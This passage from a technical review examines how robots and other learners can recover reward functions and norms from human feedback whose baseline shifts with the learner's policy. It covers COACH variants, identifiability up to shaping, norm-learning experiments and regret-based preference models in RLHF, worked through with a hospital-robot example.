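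COACH's success with improvement feedback confirms the mathematics, but the simulated teacher computed that feedback from the learner's exact policy. The test therefore doesn't show how well COACH works with a person who misjudges the policy. Its good results with action feedback are encouraging because they suggest that COACH can work even if the teacher doesn't use a moving baseline.

### E-COACH and the missing discount

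Shah and colleagues found a gap between the theory and the algorithm. In the policy gradient theorem, a visit at step t counts γ^t, but COACH gives a visit at step 10 the same weight as one at step 0. Their variant, E-COACH (for "episodic"), restores the factor. It also uses a trace that does not decay, so each score affects every earlier action in the episode:

e ← e + ∇log π(a_t | s_t)

θ ← θ + α γ^t f e

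Shah and colleagues' counterexample has five situations. From the middle one, going left gives a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right gives 10 and then nothing. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ, where γ is the discount factor, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. They argue that if the teacher's feedback is just these rewards, COACH behaves as if γ were 1 and goes left whatever γ actually is.

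The example is less damaging to COACH than it looks, because COACH's decay rate, λ, can discount later feedback. With λ = γ = 0.5, COACH credits going left with 4 + 5 = 9 and going right with 10, so it correctly chooses to go right. The only choice comes at step 0, where γ^t is 1 and so has no effect.

Nota and Thomas (2019) give a stronger example in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, which covers policy-gradient methods in general. They prove that without the outer γ^t, the average update need not be the gradient of any function. They also describe a task in which this update leads to the worst possible policy. One parameter controls two successive choices between actions A and B. Always choosing A gives rewards of +1, −2 and +100, while always choosing B gives −1, +2 and −100. With γ = 0, only the first reward should count, so A is better. Without the outer factor, the learner also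 gives full weight to the second choice, where B looks better by 4, and this outweighs A's lead of 2 at the first choice. The learner ends up always choosing B, which is the worst policy with or without discounting.

The harm arises because the two choices share a parameter. If each situation has its own preferences and the scores are exact advantages, leaving out γ^t only changes how fast the learner improves in different situations. Omitting the factor is also common. Nota and Thomas reviewed eight well-known algorithms, all implemented without it, and found only one paper that acknowledged the omission.

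Restoring the factor makes later feedback count for less. With γ = 0.9, a score at step 50 has about 0.5% of the weight of a score at the start. If the robot reached the quiet ward late in its round, the nurse's criticism there would have almost no effect on E-COACH's update.

### What Shah and colleagues prove

Shah and colleagues give convergence proofs for E-COACH with three kinds of feedback.

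If the score is the *reward* for a single step, the undecayed trace adds up later rewards, and the average update matches that of REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method. This update increases J until the policy reaches a local optimum or a *saddle point*, where the gradient is zero but the policy is not locally best. The COACH paper acknowledges that human trainers do not typically give this kind of feedback.

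For *policy* feedback, the teacher gives 1 if the action matches her target policy and 0 otherwise. E-COACH sums these labels as rewards, and always matching the target earns the highest possible total, 1 + γ + γ² + …. This total assumes that correct actions keep earning 1 forever. If the session ends at the goal, a learner may earn more by going back and forth than by reaching it, as in the eight-by-five grid. The proof also assumes that E-COACH gets close to the best policy for the summed labels, but the argument for reward feedback guarantees only a local optimum or a saddle point.

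With *advantage* feedback, the trace adds only noise, as it does in Real-time COACH, so the average update is the policy gradient again.

All three proofs assume that the feedback has exactly the stated form, at least on average. They also treat the policy as fixed during an episode, although the algorithm adjusts it after every step. This is a reasonable approximation when the adjustments are small.

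### Why two studies disagree about TAMER

Shah and colleagues tested E-COACH, TAMER and Q-learning in a 10×10 grid, with ten runs of 150 episodes each. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did badly with reward feedback, as one would expect of a method that looks only one step ahead. It also had difficulty with advantage feedback, which seems to contradict MacGlashan and colleagues' simulation, where Shah and colleagues say TAMER did well.

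The two results conflict less than this suggests, because MacGlashan and colleagues plotted the median run while Shah and colleagues plotted the mean. If 71% of runs reach the goal in nine steps and 29% time out at 1,000, the median is 9 but the mean is about 296. TAMER's median became comparable to COACH's after about ten episodes, even though 29% of TAMER's runs never improved.

The studies also used different versions of TAMER. Shah and colleagues used the 2008 original, while MacGlashan and colleagues describe a simplified version that adds a fraction of each score to a running total. Praise that shrinks over time cannot lower such a total, so the failed runs must have a different cause from the TurtleBot's unlearning.

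Q-learning's better result in the later study could be partly luck. If its true failure rate is 14%, all ten runs would still succeed about 22% of the time. The grids and settings also differed between the studies, and Shah and colleagues say they have no proof that Q-learning converges with advantage feedback.

### Deep COACH and the replay of old scores

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) adapted COACH to a neural network whose only input is the pixels of the video game Minecraft. Such networks normally need a lot of data, but a person gives little feedback, so *Deep COACH* stores each score with up to ten preceding steps and, at every step, trains again on a random sample of 16 stored sequences.

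This removes the property that protected COACH from stale labels. The algorithm keeps updating from stored scores while the trainer is silent, so silence no longer leaves the policy unchanged.

Arumugam and colleagues correct for the age of the data with a ratio of probabilities:

∇log π_now(a|s) × π_now(a|s) / π_then(a|s)

If the robot is now twice as likely to take an action as it was when the action was scored, the action counts double. This corrects for how often the old policy took the action, but doesn't change the score itself.

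In the ward example, weighting old feedback by the probability ratio might be enough under ideal conditions. The old scores differ from today's only by a constant, which drops out if the stored trips include every route in the right proportions. The weighting fails in the errand example. The nurse rightly gave the pharmacy errand −2.5 when the robot still sped through the ward, but the errand deserves +2 now that the robot goes round. If the robot still chooses each errand half the time, the ratio is 1 and the old −2.5 counts in full. Changing the probabilities wouldn't help, because the ratio is never negative and so can't make a negative score positive.

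Deep COACH does not meet the ideal conditions at the ward either. Its scores are only −1, 0 or +1, so a nurse who once welcomed any improvement on speeding would have given +1 to both driving slowly and going round. When those labels are replayed to a robot that now goes round on 90% of trips, they slightly strengthen slow driving, whereas up-to-date labels would weaken it. Deep COACH also always takes its most probable action, although the correction assumes that it samples actions from its policy. Arumugam and colleagues accept this departure from the theory because trainers found it hard to judge an agent that kept switching between actions.

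In the experiments, two of the authors trained agents to reach a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 scores. Deep TAMER, the corresponding version of TAMER, also learned to reach the block, but it kept stopping on patrol. The original COACH did poorly at both tasks. There were only five runs of the first task and three of the second, and Arumugam and colleagues leave tests with untrained users to future work.

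Late in the patrol task, Deep COACH sometimes cut through the middle of the room. Arumugam and colleagues attribute these lapses to a few updates from stored feedback, and the agent usually recovered after a few more. The lapses could come from stale feedback or from the general tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones, and the experiment did not separate the two.

### How far the convergence guarantee reaches

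MacGlashan and colleagues claim only that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. Agarwal and colleagues later proved a stronger result for a softmax policy with separate preferences for every situation. Exact gradient steps, if small enough, converge to the best policy, provided that the learner has some chance of starting in each situation. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that the remaining shortfall in value shrinks at a rate of 1/t or faster, where t is the number of updates.

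COACH can take a very long time to change a policy that already strongly favours one action. If the robot drives slowly on 99% of trips and tries each other route on 0.5%, one average update with α = 1 raises its chance of going round from 0.5% to only 0.505%. Arumugam and colleagues saw a similar problem with the original COACH, which occasionally locked into repeating one action that no amount of feedback could change. They suspected that the cause was the way it mapped images to actions, but the gradient also shrinks as one action comes to dominate, which would have the same effect. To counter this, Deep COACH adds a bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out, so that a few scores can visibly change what the agent does.

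The condition on starting situations matters just as much. Suppose the robot usually speeds at the ward and chooses the pharmacy on only one trip in 20. The pharmacy errand is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, compared with 5 for the laboratory, so accurate advantage scores discourage the robot from choosing the pharmacy. Going round the ward would make the pharmacy the better errand, but the nurse has fewer chances to teach this as the robot's visits to the ward become rarer. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether gradient steps still reach the best policy when some situations are never starting points. The nurse can avoid the problem by sometimes starting the robot at the ward entrance and teaching it from there.

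## Recovering a stable norm from moving feedback

COACH can teach the hospital robot to go round the ward, but the robot learns only a policy. The nurse's norm covers every quiet ward, including those in buildings the robot has never entered. To apply the norm there, the robot has to infer the fixed standard behind her shifting scores.

### Why a good policy is not enough

Suppose the robot goes round the ward on 90% of its trips, speeds through it on 5% and drives slowly through it on 5%. If building work then blocks the detour, the robot following this policy is equally likely to speed or drive slowly, although the nurse considers speeding 6 points worse. The robot has learned which option is best but not how the other two compare.

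When feedback measures advantage, or how much better an action is than the robot's usual behavior, a robot that gets no reaction cannot tell whether it has learned a norm or the person has no preference. A nurse who gives this kind of feedback doesn't react to a robot that always goes round the beds, because going round is no better than usual. She doesn't react in the storeroom either, because she doesn't care which way it drives there. She would scold the robot for speeding past the beds but not for speeding past the shelves, and a robot that no longer speeds will never see that difference.

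In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) ask how behaviour that a caregiver has taught can continue once she is gone. In their model, social feedback trains an internal reward model, which supplies rewards when the feedback stops. If the teacher judges by improvement, whether the behaviour continues depends on what the internal model has learned. A model that only predicted the nurse's latest scores would give the robot almost no reward for going round once it had to manage alone.

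### Working back from the scores to the reward

The robot knows its own policy at every moment. It can therefore ask which fixed reward function would have produced the scores it received, if each score was an advantage under the policy it had at the time. With π_i for the policy at the time of score i, the assumption is

score_i = A_R^{π_i}(s_i, a_i) + noise

where A_R^{π_i} is the advantage that a candidate reward function R implies. The usual assumption has R(s, a) in place of the advantage. If the noise is bell-shaped with standard deviation σ, the likelihood of all the scores is

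P(scores | R) ∝ Π_i exp( −[ score_i − A_R^{π_i}(s_i, a_i) ]² / 2σ² )

The robot uses Bayes' rule to raise its belief in the reward functions that make this product large. It has to store its current policy with each score, but old scores remain usable after the policy changes because the robot always compares each one with the behaviour the nurse was judging.

None of the methods described so far works this way. The ward shows what the approach could achieve with exact scores, which real teachers do not give.

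### Two contradictory scores that fix three values

At the ward, the robot has to find three numbers: the long-run values q of speeding, driving slowly and going round. The score for route a under policy π is

score = q_a − Σ_b π(b) q_b

Take the two scores for driving slowly that did so much damage when the robot averaged them. The nurse gave +5.2 when the robot usually sped and −3.3 when it usually went round. Setting the value of speeding to 0 as a reference point gives

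0.95 q_slow − 0.05 q_round = 5.2

0.95 q_slow − 0.90 q_round = −3.3

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.85 q_round = 8.5, so going round is worth 10 and driving slowly is worth 6. The robot has recovered both values without using any scores for going round. The nurse's standard rose when going round became routine, and the size of that rise shows how much she values going round.

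The choice of 0 for speeding was arbitrary. Adding 100 to all three values would also raise every baseline by 100 and leave every score unchanged. The robot therefore recovers 0, 6 and 10 only up to an added constant, but it recovers the same gaps under all three policies: going round is worth 4 more than driving slowly, and driving slowly is worth 6 more than speeding.

The robot can also check whether the nurse scores by advantage. The table near the start lists nine of her scores, for three routes under three policies. The advantage model reproduces all nine with only two unknown gaps. A model that gives each route one fixed score has three unknowns and still misses some entries by 4.5 points.

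The robot can learn more from the score for a route it rarely takes than from the score for a habitual one. A route's value has a weight of 1 − π(a) in its score, which is 0.95 for a route the robot takes on 5% of trips and 0.1 for one it takes on 90%. If the robot already knows the other two values, an error of 1 point in the score for the habitual route becomes an error of 10 points in its estimated value. The robot would need about 90 times as many scores for the habitual route as for the rare one to estimate both values with the same precision. It can therefore learn most about the norm early in training, when it still varies its routes.

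If the robot always goes round, the weight is zero. Every candidate reward function then predicts a score of 0 for going round, so the nurse's silence doesn't change the robot's beliefs. With SABL, the same silence could erase the norm. The robot can tell mastery from indifference by its record of early trips, because in the storeroom even speeding would have drawn no reaction on those trips.

### When the nurse judges an outdated robot

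The calculation assumes that the nurse knows the robot's policy. Suppose she has not noticed that it now goes round, and still gives +5.2 for driving slowly. The second equation becomes

0.95 q_slow − 0.90 q_round = 5.2

and the solution is q_round = 0 and q_slow ≈ 5.5. The robot would conclude that going round is no better than speeding.

It can protect itself by giving up the assumption that it knows her baseline. It divides training into stages and treats her baseline in each stage as one more unknown:

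score = q_a − b_stage

The robot now learns only from differences between scores in the same stage, so it no longer matters what she thinks it usually does. However, it needs scores for at least two routes in each stage, and it would learn nothing about the values from the two scores for driving slowly. A compromise is to model how quickly her expectations follow the robot's behaviour and to estimate that speed from the scores.

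Her slider does not have to use the same units as the reward either. If she gives half a point for every point of advantage, the robot recovers gaps of 3 and 2 instead of 6 and 4. The order of the routes and the ratio between the gaps stay the same.

### Choices with later consequences

At the ward, a fixed value for each route was enough because nothing later depended on the choice. The choice of errand is different. Accurate scores put the pharmacy 5 points below the laboratory if the robot always speeds at the ward, but 4 points above it if the robot always goes round. No pair of fixed values can produce both gaps. The robot has to work out the value of the pharmacy errand from its parts:

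Q(pharmacy) = R(pharmacy) + γ V^π(ward)

With R(pharmacy) = 0, R(laboratory) = 5 and γ = 0.9, this gives 0 − 5 = −5 for a robot that speeds and 9 − 5 = +4 for one that goes round. To use the likelihood here, the robot needs a model of where each action leads and its own policy for later choices. Once it has both, every advantage is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, and finding the best-fitting reward function is an ordinary least-squares problem.

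The changes in the nurse's scores also show how far ahead she looks. When the robot changed from speeding to going round, the ward became worth 10 more and the gap between the errands rose by 9, so her discount factor must be 9/10. By contrast, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows that if people compare single steps by their immediate reward, the discount factor has no effect on their answers, so it cannot be recovered from any amount of such data.

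### What advantages leave open

Even perfect scores for every action in every situation do not determine the reward function completely. Adding a shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), to the reward lowers every total from situation s by Φ(s), whatever the robot does, so Q and V fall by the same amount:

[ Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s) ] − [ V^π(s) − Φ(s) ] = A^π(s, a)

This holds for every policy, so watching the nurse score the robot under more policies cannot reveal whether the shaping term is there.

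Shaping is also the only thing that remains open. Suppose two reward functions give the same advantages for one policy, for every action in every situation, and let D be the difference between them. Advantages add up in the same way as rewards, so the advantage of D is zero everywhere:

D(s, a) + γE[ V_D(s′) ] − V_D(s) = 0

Rearranging gives D(s, a) = V_D(s) − γE[ V_D(s′) ], which is a shaping term with Φ = −V_D, averaged over the next state s′. Once we have a full set of scores for one policy, scores for more policies therefore don't narrow down the reward function any further.

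Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the corresponding result for tasks with a fixed number of steps: the rewards whose advantage is zero under every policy are exactly the shaping terms. They also show that knowing the advantages only for the states and actions that one policy visits leaves the reward less determined, since the rewards for actions this policy never takes could be anything. Varied behaviour during training is therefore still useful, because it gives the learner feedback on more actions.

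Subtracting the baseline loses the information. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues what can be learned about a reward function from unlimited data of different kinds. Long-run values (Q) determine the average reward of every action, with no ambiguity from shaping. A nurse who scored routes by their value, without subtracting a baseline, would therefore teach the robot more about the reward.

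Adding demonstrations would not resolve this ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues show that demonstrations from an expert who chooses better actions more often, by a known softmax rule, also determine the reward only up to shaping. They prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity if each rules out rewards that the other allows. In a single environment, however, most sources seem to rule out much the same rewards.

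### Why this matters in a new building

Inside the original hospital, shaping does no harm because it never changes which policy is best. The danger comes when the robot takes its reward function elsewhere. Here are two reward functions that imply identical scores in the old building under every policy:

| | Laboratory errand | Pharmacy errand | Speeding past the ward | Driving slowly | Going round |
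|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points at the ward | 5 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Points for the errand, penalties at the ward | 5 | 9 | −10 | −4 | 0 |

With either row, the pharmacy errand is worth 9 to a robot that goes round the ward and 0 to one that speeds. Suppose the robot moves to a hospital where the way to the pharmacy does not pass a ward. With the upper row, the errand is now worth 0 and the robot always chooses the laboratory, whereas with the lower row it is worth 9 and the robot fetches the medicine. The upper row also gives the robot a reason to seek out quiet wards, since it earns points each time it goes round one.

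The lower row differs from the upper one by a shaping term that adds 9 for reaching the ward and subtracts 10 for leaving it. The robot attached the 9 to choosing the pharmacy, so the two reward functions are no longer equivalent when that choice leads somewhere other than the ward. If it had attached the 9 to arriving at the ward, it would not receive the 9 in the new building, and the two functions would still agree on the best policy.

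However, when rewards depend on the next situation, Skalse and colleagues prove that data from the old environment may not constrain an action's reward wherever that action leads to different results in the new one. The old data only cover transitions that happened, so the reward for any other transition could take any value.

Feedback from more than one building can distinguish the two rows. If the nurse also scored the robot in a building with no ward on the pharmacy route, and the robot chose the two errands equally often, the upper row would predict −2.5 for the pharmacy and the lower row +2. Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments. Their results assume unlimited data and a correct model of the person who gives it. They note that real data sets are finite and that people seldom fit the model exactly.

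### Norm learning in a grid world

Hsiung and colleagues stored a norm as a reward function. Their results with simulated teachers looked bad for policy-dependent feedback, partly because of how the learner worked.

The grid had five rows and ten columns of cells, each in one of five colours. The learner kept one reward value per colour, collected on entering a cell of that colour, and had to learn that the goal's colour was good and the prohibited colours were bad. A table this small removes most of the shaping problem, because a shaping term depends on both the cell the learner leaves and the one it enters, while the table uses only the colour of the cell entered. If at least two neighbouring cells share a colour, the only shaping the table can represent is the same constant added to all five values.

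Whenever the learner received feedback, it adjusted the colour values w, solved the whole grid again, and derived a softmax policy from the new action-values. It handled instructions by making the instructed actions as probable as possible. For a score f it followed the gradient

f ∇_w log π(a|s; w)

This is COACH's update applied to colour values instead of action preferences, so praise for an action changed the values to make that action more likely. The learner did not infer which rewards would have led the teacher to give that score, so its reward function may not match the teacher's.

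The researchers built six teachers. Two were policy-dependent and scored actions by their advantage under the learner's current policy, either as raw numbers or as whole numbers from −2 to 2. The other four ignored the learner's habits:

- one always named the best action
- two scored actions by their advantage under the teacher's own optimal policy, again as raw numbers or on the scale from −2 to 2
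- one ranked the latest action on the assumption that the learner would behave perfectly from then on, with an extra penalty for entering a prohibited cell.

They tested learners with discount factors from 0.1 to 0.9 and averaged the results over 50 random seeds. To measure success, they started the learner in each of the 50 cells, had it take its most probable actions, and recorded the number of violations and the share of starting cells from which it reached the goal.

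The policy-dependent teacher with the −2 to 2 scale produced the trade-off described earlier between reaching the goal and keeping the rules. Learners trained by the teacher that ranked only the latest action committed few violations at every discount factor, and the far-sighted ones also reached the goal.

Hsiung and colleagues attribute the policy-dependent teacher's worse results to a mismatch of time horizons. That teacher judged the long-run consequences of the learner's behaviour, using a high discount factor and without knowing the learner's discount factor. The learner interpreted each score as an evaluation of the immediate consequence of its last action. The better teacher's scores did evaluate the last action, so the learner interpreted them correctly.

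This example, with invented numbers, illustrates how the trade-off could arise. Suppose entering a prohibited cell loses 2 points, and the cell is next to a goal worth 10. A far-sighted learner that enters the cell will go on to the goal, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the step is worth −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7. If the learner's usual behaviour is worth 4, the teacher scores the violation at 7 − 4 = +3. A short-sighted learner may never reach the goal afterwards, in which case the step is worth −2. If its usual behaviour is worth 0, the teacher scores the violation at −2. The teacher would then encourage the violation only in learners that go on to reach the goal.

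None of this rules out a learner that models how feedback depends on its policy. Such a learner would treat +3 as an improvement of 3 over its behaviour at the time, and could still infer that the cell itself carried a penalty of 2. It could also estimate the teacher's discount factor, as in the errand example, instead of assuming one. Hsiung and colleagues did not test such a learner. A cleaner experiment would also hold the teacher's horizon and the penalty for violations fixed and change only the baseline.

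In a further test, the teacher chose at random at each step whether to instruct or evaluate. The proportions made only a modest difference. More instruction tended to reduce violations, while more evaluation tended to help the learner reach the goal, and the best compromise was 70% instruction and 30% evaluation. The evaluations came from the policy-independent teacher, so it is unknown whether instruction would also help a learner whose scores have a moving baseline. There is some reason to expect that it would, since the correct instruction for a given situation stays the same throughout training.

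### Feedback about whole rooms

*Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, by an overlapping group of researchers, extends the approach. Its algorithm again combines instructions and scores in a single likelihood, and searches for the reward function whose policies are most likely to satisfy the teacher's norms. In a grid world with simulated teachers, a robot that responded to both kinds of teaching learned to reach its goal with few norm violations.

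The main addition was more abstract feedback: teachers could indicate which rooms were acceptable to pass through, instead of commenting on how the robot moved inside a room. This sped up learning and improved the robot's performance.

Room-level feedback could also help with a moving baseline, though the paper does not claim this. A nurse who marks the ward as off limits is describing the norm itself and does not need to compare the robot's behavior with what it did yesterday. She might still, however, mark a room as acceptable because the robot used to choose worse ones. Room-level feedback also transfers more easily to a new building, which will have the same kinds of rooms but different corridors.

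### Progress is not permission

Even if the robot has recovered the values 0, 6 and 10 correctly, it still does not know whether driving slowly is forbidden. A reward function ranks actions but does not specify which ones are allowed, as a norm does. A nurse who regarded slow driving as acceptable but not ideal could hold exactly the same values as one who regarded it as a breach.

The sign of the nurse's score does not show which behavior the norm permits, since she may praise the robot only for improving. The likelihood attributes changes in her score to the robot's own progress, so the robot does not infer that she has changed her mind. However, the robot could still treat breaking the norm as acceptable whenever the benefit is large enough.

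If the robot carries an urgent delivery and the shorter way through the ward saves time worth 5 points, driving slowly scores 6 + 5 = 11 and going round still scores 10, so the robot will wake the patients. If it treated the norm as a constraint, it would first remove every forbidden action and then pick the best of the rest, so no amount of saved time could lead it to break the norm. The nurse may well allow exceptions for emergencies, but the robot cannot learn from ordinary scores how large those exceptions are.

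Scores for settled habits may offer a clue. Suppose the nurse's score has a part that never moves:

score = A^π(s, a) + g(s, a)

If the robot always drives slowly, the advantage of driving slowly is zero, so the score equals g. A nurse who cares only about improvement will stay silent, while one who sees a breach will keep criticising it. But the steady group in the virtual-dog experiment also criticised a habit that broke no rule, so persistent criticism alone would not prove that the action is forbidden.

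Another approach is to learn the constraints from a source with no baseline. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little have the learner infer from expert demonstrations which actions are obligatory or permitted in certain situations. The learner must then take the actions it has inferred are obligatory, which also leaves it much less to explore. The hospital robot could learn its constraints by watching experienced porters and use the nurse's scores only to choose among permitted routes. But experts' behavior doesn't always reflect a norm. Porters may never drive slowly past the beds simply because they are in a hurry, and the robot could wrongly infer that driving slowly there is not permitted.

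Verbal feedback can separate whether the robot has improved from whether its behavior is acceptable, as in "better than yesterday, but you are still too close to the beds". Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) built a system that splits free-form comments into positive and negative sentiment about particular features of the task, then infers the teacher's reward function from them. Such a system could attach the praise in this comment to the robot's speed and the criticism to its distance from the beds. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes instructions, which convey the policy a speaker wants, from descriptions, which convey the reward function. Instructions are better for an agent with little autonomy, but a robot that has to work alone in a new building would gain more from a description, such as "patients need quiet at night".

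### Combining several kinds of feedback

Scores, instructions, demonstrations and comments could all inform one estimate of the reward. Jeon and colleagues designed their framework, reward-rational choice, for this purpose. If the nurse expects the robot to follow its current policy, their formula for praise becomes

P(praise) = 1 / [ 1 + exp( −β A^π(s, a) ) ]

The framework can therefore represent policy-dependent feedback, and it includes a version of the likelihood for teachers who only press "good" or "bad". The general principle does not automatically include the learner's policy, so the modeler has to add it to the formula.

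A moving baseline can make simple praise more informative. Skalse and colleagues note that when a perfectly consistent person compares fixed paths, the robot can learn only the order of the paths from her answers, not the distances between them. But suppose the robot speeds on some trips, goes round on a fraction p of them, and only occasionally tries driving slowly. Its usual behaviour is worth about 10p, so the nurse praises slow driving while p is below 0.6 and criticises it when p is higher. The robot can infer from the point where she switches that driving slowly lies 60% of the way from speeding to going round in value. Economists measure preferences in the same way, by finding the gamble between a bad and a good outcome that a person values as much as getting a middling outcome for certain.

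*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) combines feedback types differently, by treating each piece of feedback as an ordering. It does this because reward-rational choice can be hard to apply directly when a demonstration is a choice from an enormous and possibly infinite set of alternatives. Treated as orderings, the nurse's scores don't contradict one another, because driving slowly ranks above the robot's behaviour on the first day and below its behaviour at the end. They would contradict one another if the orderings left out whose behaviour she was comparing, and when.

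*MAVRL* (2026) infers one reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings, rankings and emergency stops. Each type of feedback has its own likelihood, so nobody has to weight the types by hand. Exact Bayesian inference would be too slow, so *MAVRL* trains neural networks to approximate it. In simulated benchmarks, combining the types worked better than using any single one, and the resulting policies performed better when the environment changed.

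Neither the abstract nor the plain-language summary of *MAVRL* mentions teachers whose ratings depend on the learner's policy. The summary describes each type of feedback as a noisy clue to what the person wants, and the system's uncertainty as a sign of where feedback is scarce or contradictory. If the likelihood for ratings left out the learner's policy, the nurse's +5.2 and −3.3 would look contradictory. The robot would then become unsure about driving slowly. This is safer than confidently averaging the two scores, but the robot would miss what they together show about going round. It could use both scores if the likelihood took into account the policy at the time of each one.

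## Advantage in pairwise comparisons and language-model training

A teacher who cannot keep her scores consistent may still judge correctly which of two behaviours is better. Developers of language models rely heavily on such comparisons in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). If the nurse compares two actions against the same baseline, the baseline cancels out. Whether that solves the problem depends on what people actually compare.

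### How a choice becomes a reward model

A person watches two short clips of behaviour, σ₁ and σ₂, and picks the better one. To learn from the choice, researchers need a *preference model*, a formula for how likely people are to pick each clip. The usual one is

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic( quality(σ₁) − quality(σ₂) )

where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Two equally good clips each have a 50% chance, while a clip that leads by 4 points has a 98% chance. The learner then looks for the reward function that makes people's actual choices most probable, by minimising

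loss = −Σ log P(the clip the person chose)

The resulting *reward model* can predict a reward for behaviour that nobody has judged. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains a policy to maximise the predicted reward.

The formula leaves open what "quality" means. Most work takes it to be the *partial return*, the sum of the rewards inside the clip:

quality(σ) = Σ_t r(s_t, a_t)

The rival account is that people judge how far the clip falls short of the best possible decisions, which is its *regret*:

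regret(σ) = Σ_t [ V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t) ] = −Σ_t A\*(s_t, a_t)

quality(σ) = −regret(σ)

The star means the values assume optimal behaviour from then on. The strict nurse from the first section, who compared the robot with ideal behaviour, was reporting negative regret.

Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and the other shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the first account predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The steps towards the goal have a regret of 0, while the steps away have a regret of 4 because the vehicle has wasted two moves and needs two more to get back. The second account predicts that 98% of people will choose the first clip.

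### What people chose

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* tested the two accounts on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants learned a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, then compared pairs of clips. In the game, reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and ordinary moves lost a point or two. After the researchers removed people who misunderstood the task, 1,812 choices from 50 people remained.

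| Preference model | Loss on choices not used for fitting | Typical probability given to a person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts the losses into geometric means. The regret model predicts participants' answers better, but neither model predicts them very well. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable because participants could also answer "same".

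A second test gives clearer evidence that people consider more than the rewards in a clip. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip that left the vehicle in a better position than it started from (rank correlations of at least 0.3). That improvement is counted in regret but not in partial return.

With about 180 choices or more, the regret and partial-return models both always produced reward functions that led to near-optimal driving, but with fewer choices the regret model succeeded more often. The researchers had also collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the partial-return model. Without that batch, that model did worse than random driving.

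The experiment compared two fixed standards. It did not test whether people judged the vehicle against its own usual driving, so its results are not evidence for the moving baseline that MacGlashan and colleagues found with the virtual dog.

### An advantage mistaken for a reward

If people choose by regret but the learner models their choices using a sum of rewards, the function it learns approximates the optimal advantage, A\*, rather than the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows this and works out what happens when an algorithm then uses that function as a reward.

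Using an exact A\* as the reward ranks policies correctly because its baseline, optimal behaviour, is fixed. The best action in every situation scores 0 and all others score less, so the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best. This reward amounts to potential-based shaping with Φ = V\*, so it also speeds up learning.

An advantage measured against the learner's current policy would not work as a reward, because the baseline changes as the learner improves and every policy's expected total advantage over itself is zero.

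A learned A\* will contain errors, and some of them cause the same loops as in the dog experiments. Suppose a dog loses 1 point for each step on its way to the house, with no discounting. A step forward has an optimal advantage of 0, and a step back has −2. If the learned function is too high by 1.5 everywhere, it gives +1.5 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back. Going back and forth then earns 1 point per loop, so the dog never goes in. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot reveal the error, because it raises both clips' totals by the same amount.

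Knox and colleagues recommend extending clips past the end of the task with idle steps whose reward is fixed at 0. For example, one clip might show the dog entering the house and then idling for a step, while another shows it taking two correct steps outside. A person judging by regret finds both clips faultless, but the faulty function gives them 1.5 and 3. Training to reduce this mismatch moves the learned function back towards the right level. In simulations, this brought the highest value in each situation closer to 0, but not all the way to 0.

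The remaining errors mostly did little harm. Summing the learned advantages and taking the highest one gave different results in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of those 75, the direction of the difference matched what Knox and colleagues had predicted from whether the best loop gained or lost points. A gain encourages the learner to keep going for ever, and a loss encourages it to end the task. A regret formula generated all the preferences in these runs, so the results show how much harm the mistake does if people judge by regret, but not how often people judge that way.

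### What the rater expects the learner to do next

Judging by regret requires a rater to imagine perfect behaviour after the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people instead imagine what this particular learner would do:

quality(σ) = Σ_t γ^t A^belief(s_t, a_t)

Here A^belief is the advantage under the policy the rater attributes to the learner. If she has the learner's current policy in mind, her comparisons depend on that policy. She might instead be thinking of similar machines she has known, or of the best such a machine could do.

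Their human study found that people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected their preferences, and that simple priming could change those beliefs. Within the work on pairwise comparisons, this is the most direct evidence that people's choices depend on how competent they think the learner is. The study does not show that raters update their beliefs accurately as a learner improves.

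Some of this dependence survives the cancellation of the baseline. Without discounting or chance, the advantages in a clip add up to

(sum of rewards) + V^belief(end of clip) − V^belief(start of clip)

If both clips start in the same situation, the last term is the same for both and cancels. The middle term remains because the clips may end in different situations.

The hospital robot can choose the laboratory, worth 5, or the pharmacy, worth 9 if it then goes round the ward and 0 if it speeds. A nurse who expects it to speed will prefer the laboratory, and one who expects it to go round will prefer the pharmacy. The nurses disagree even though they share the same norm and are comparing the same two errands.

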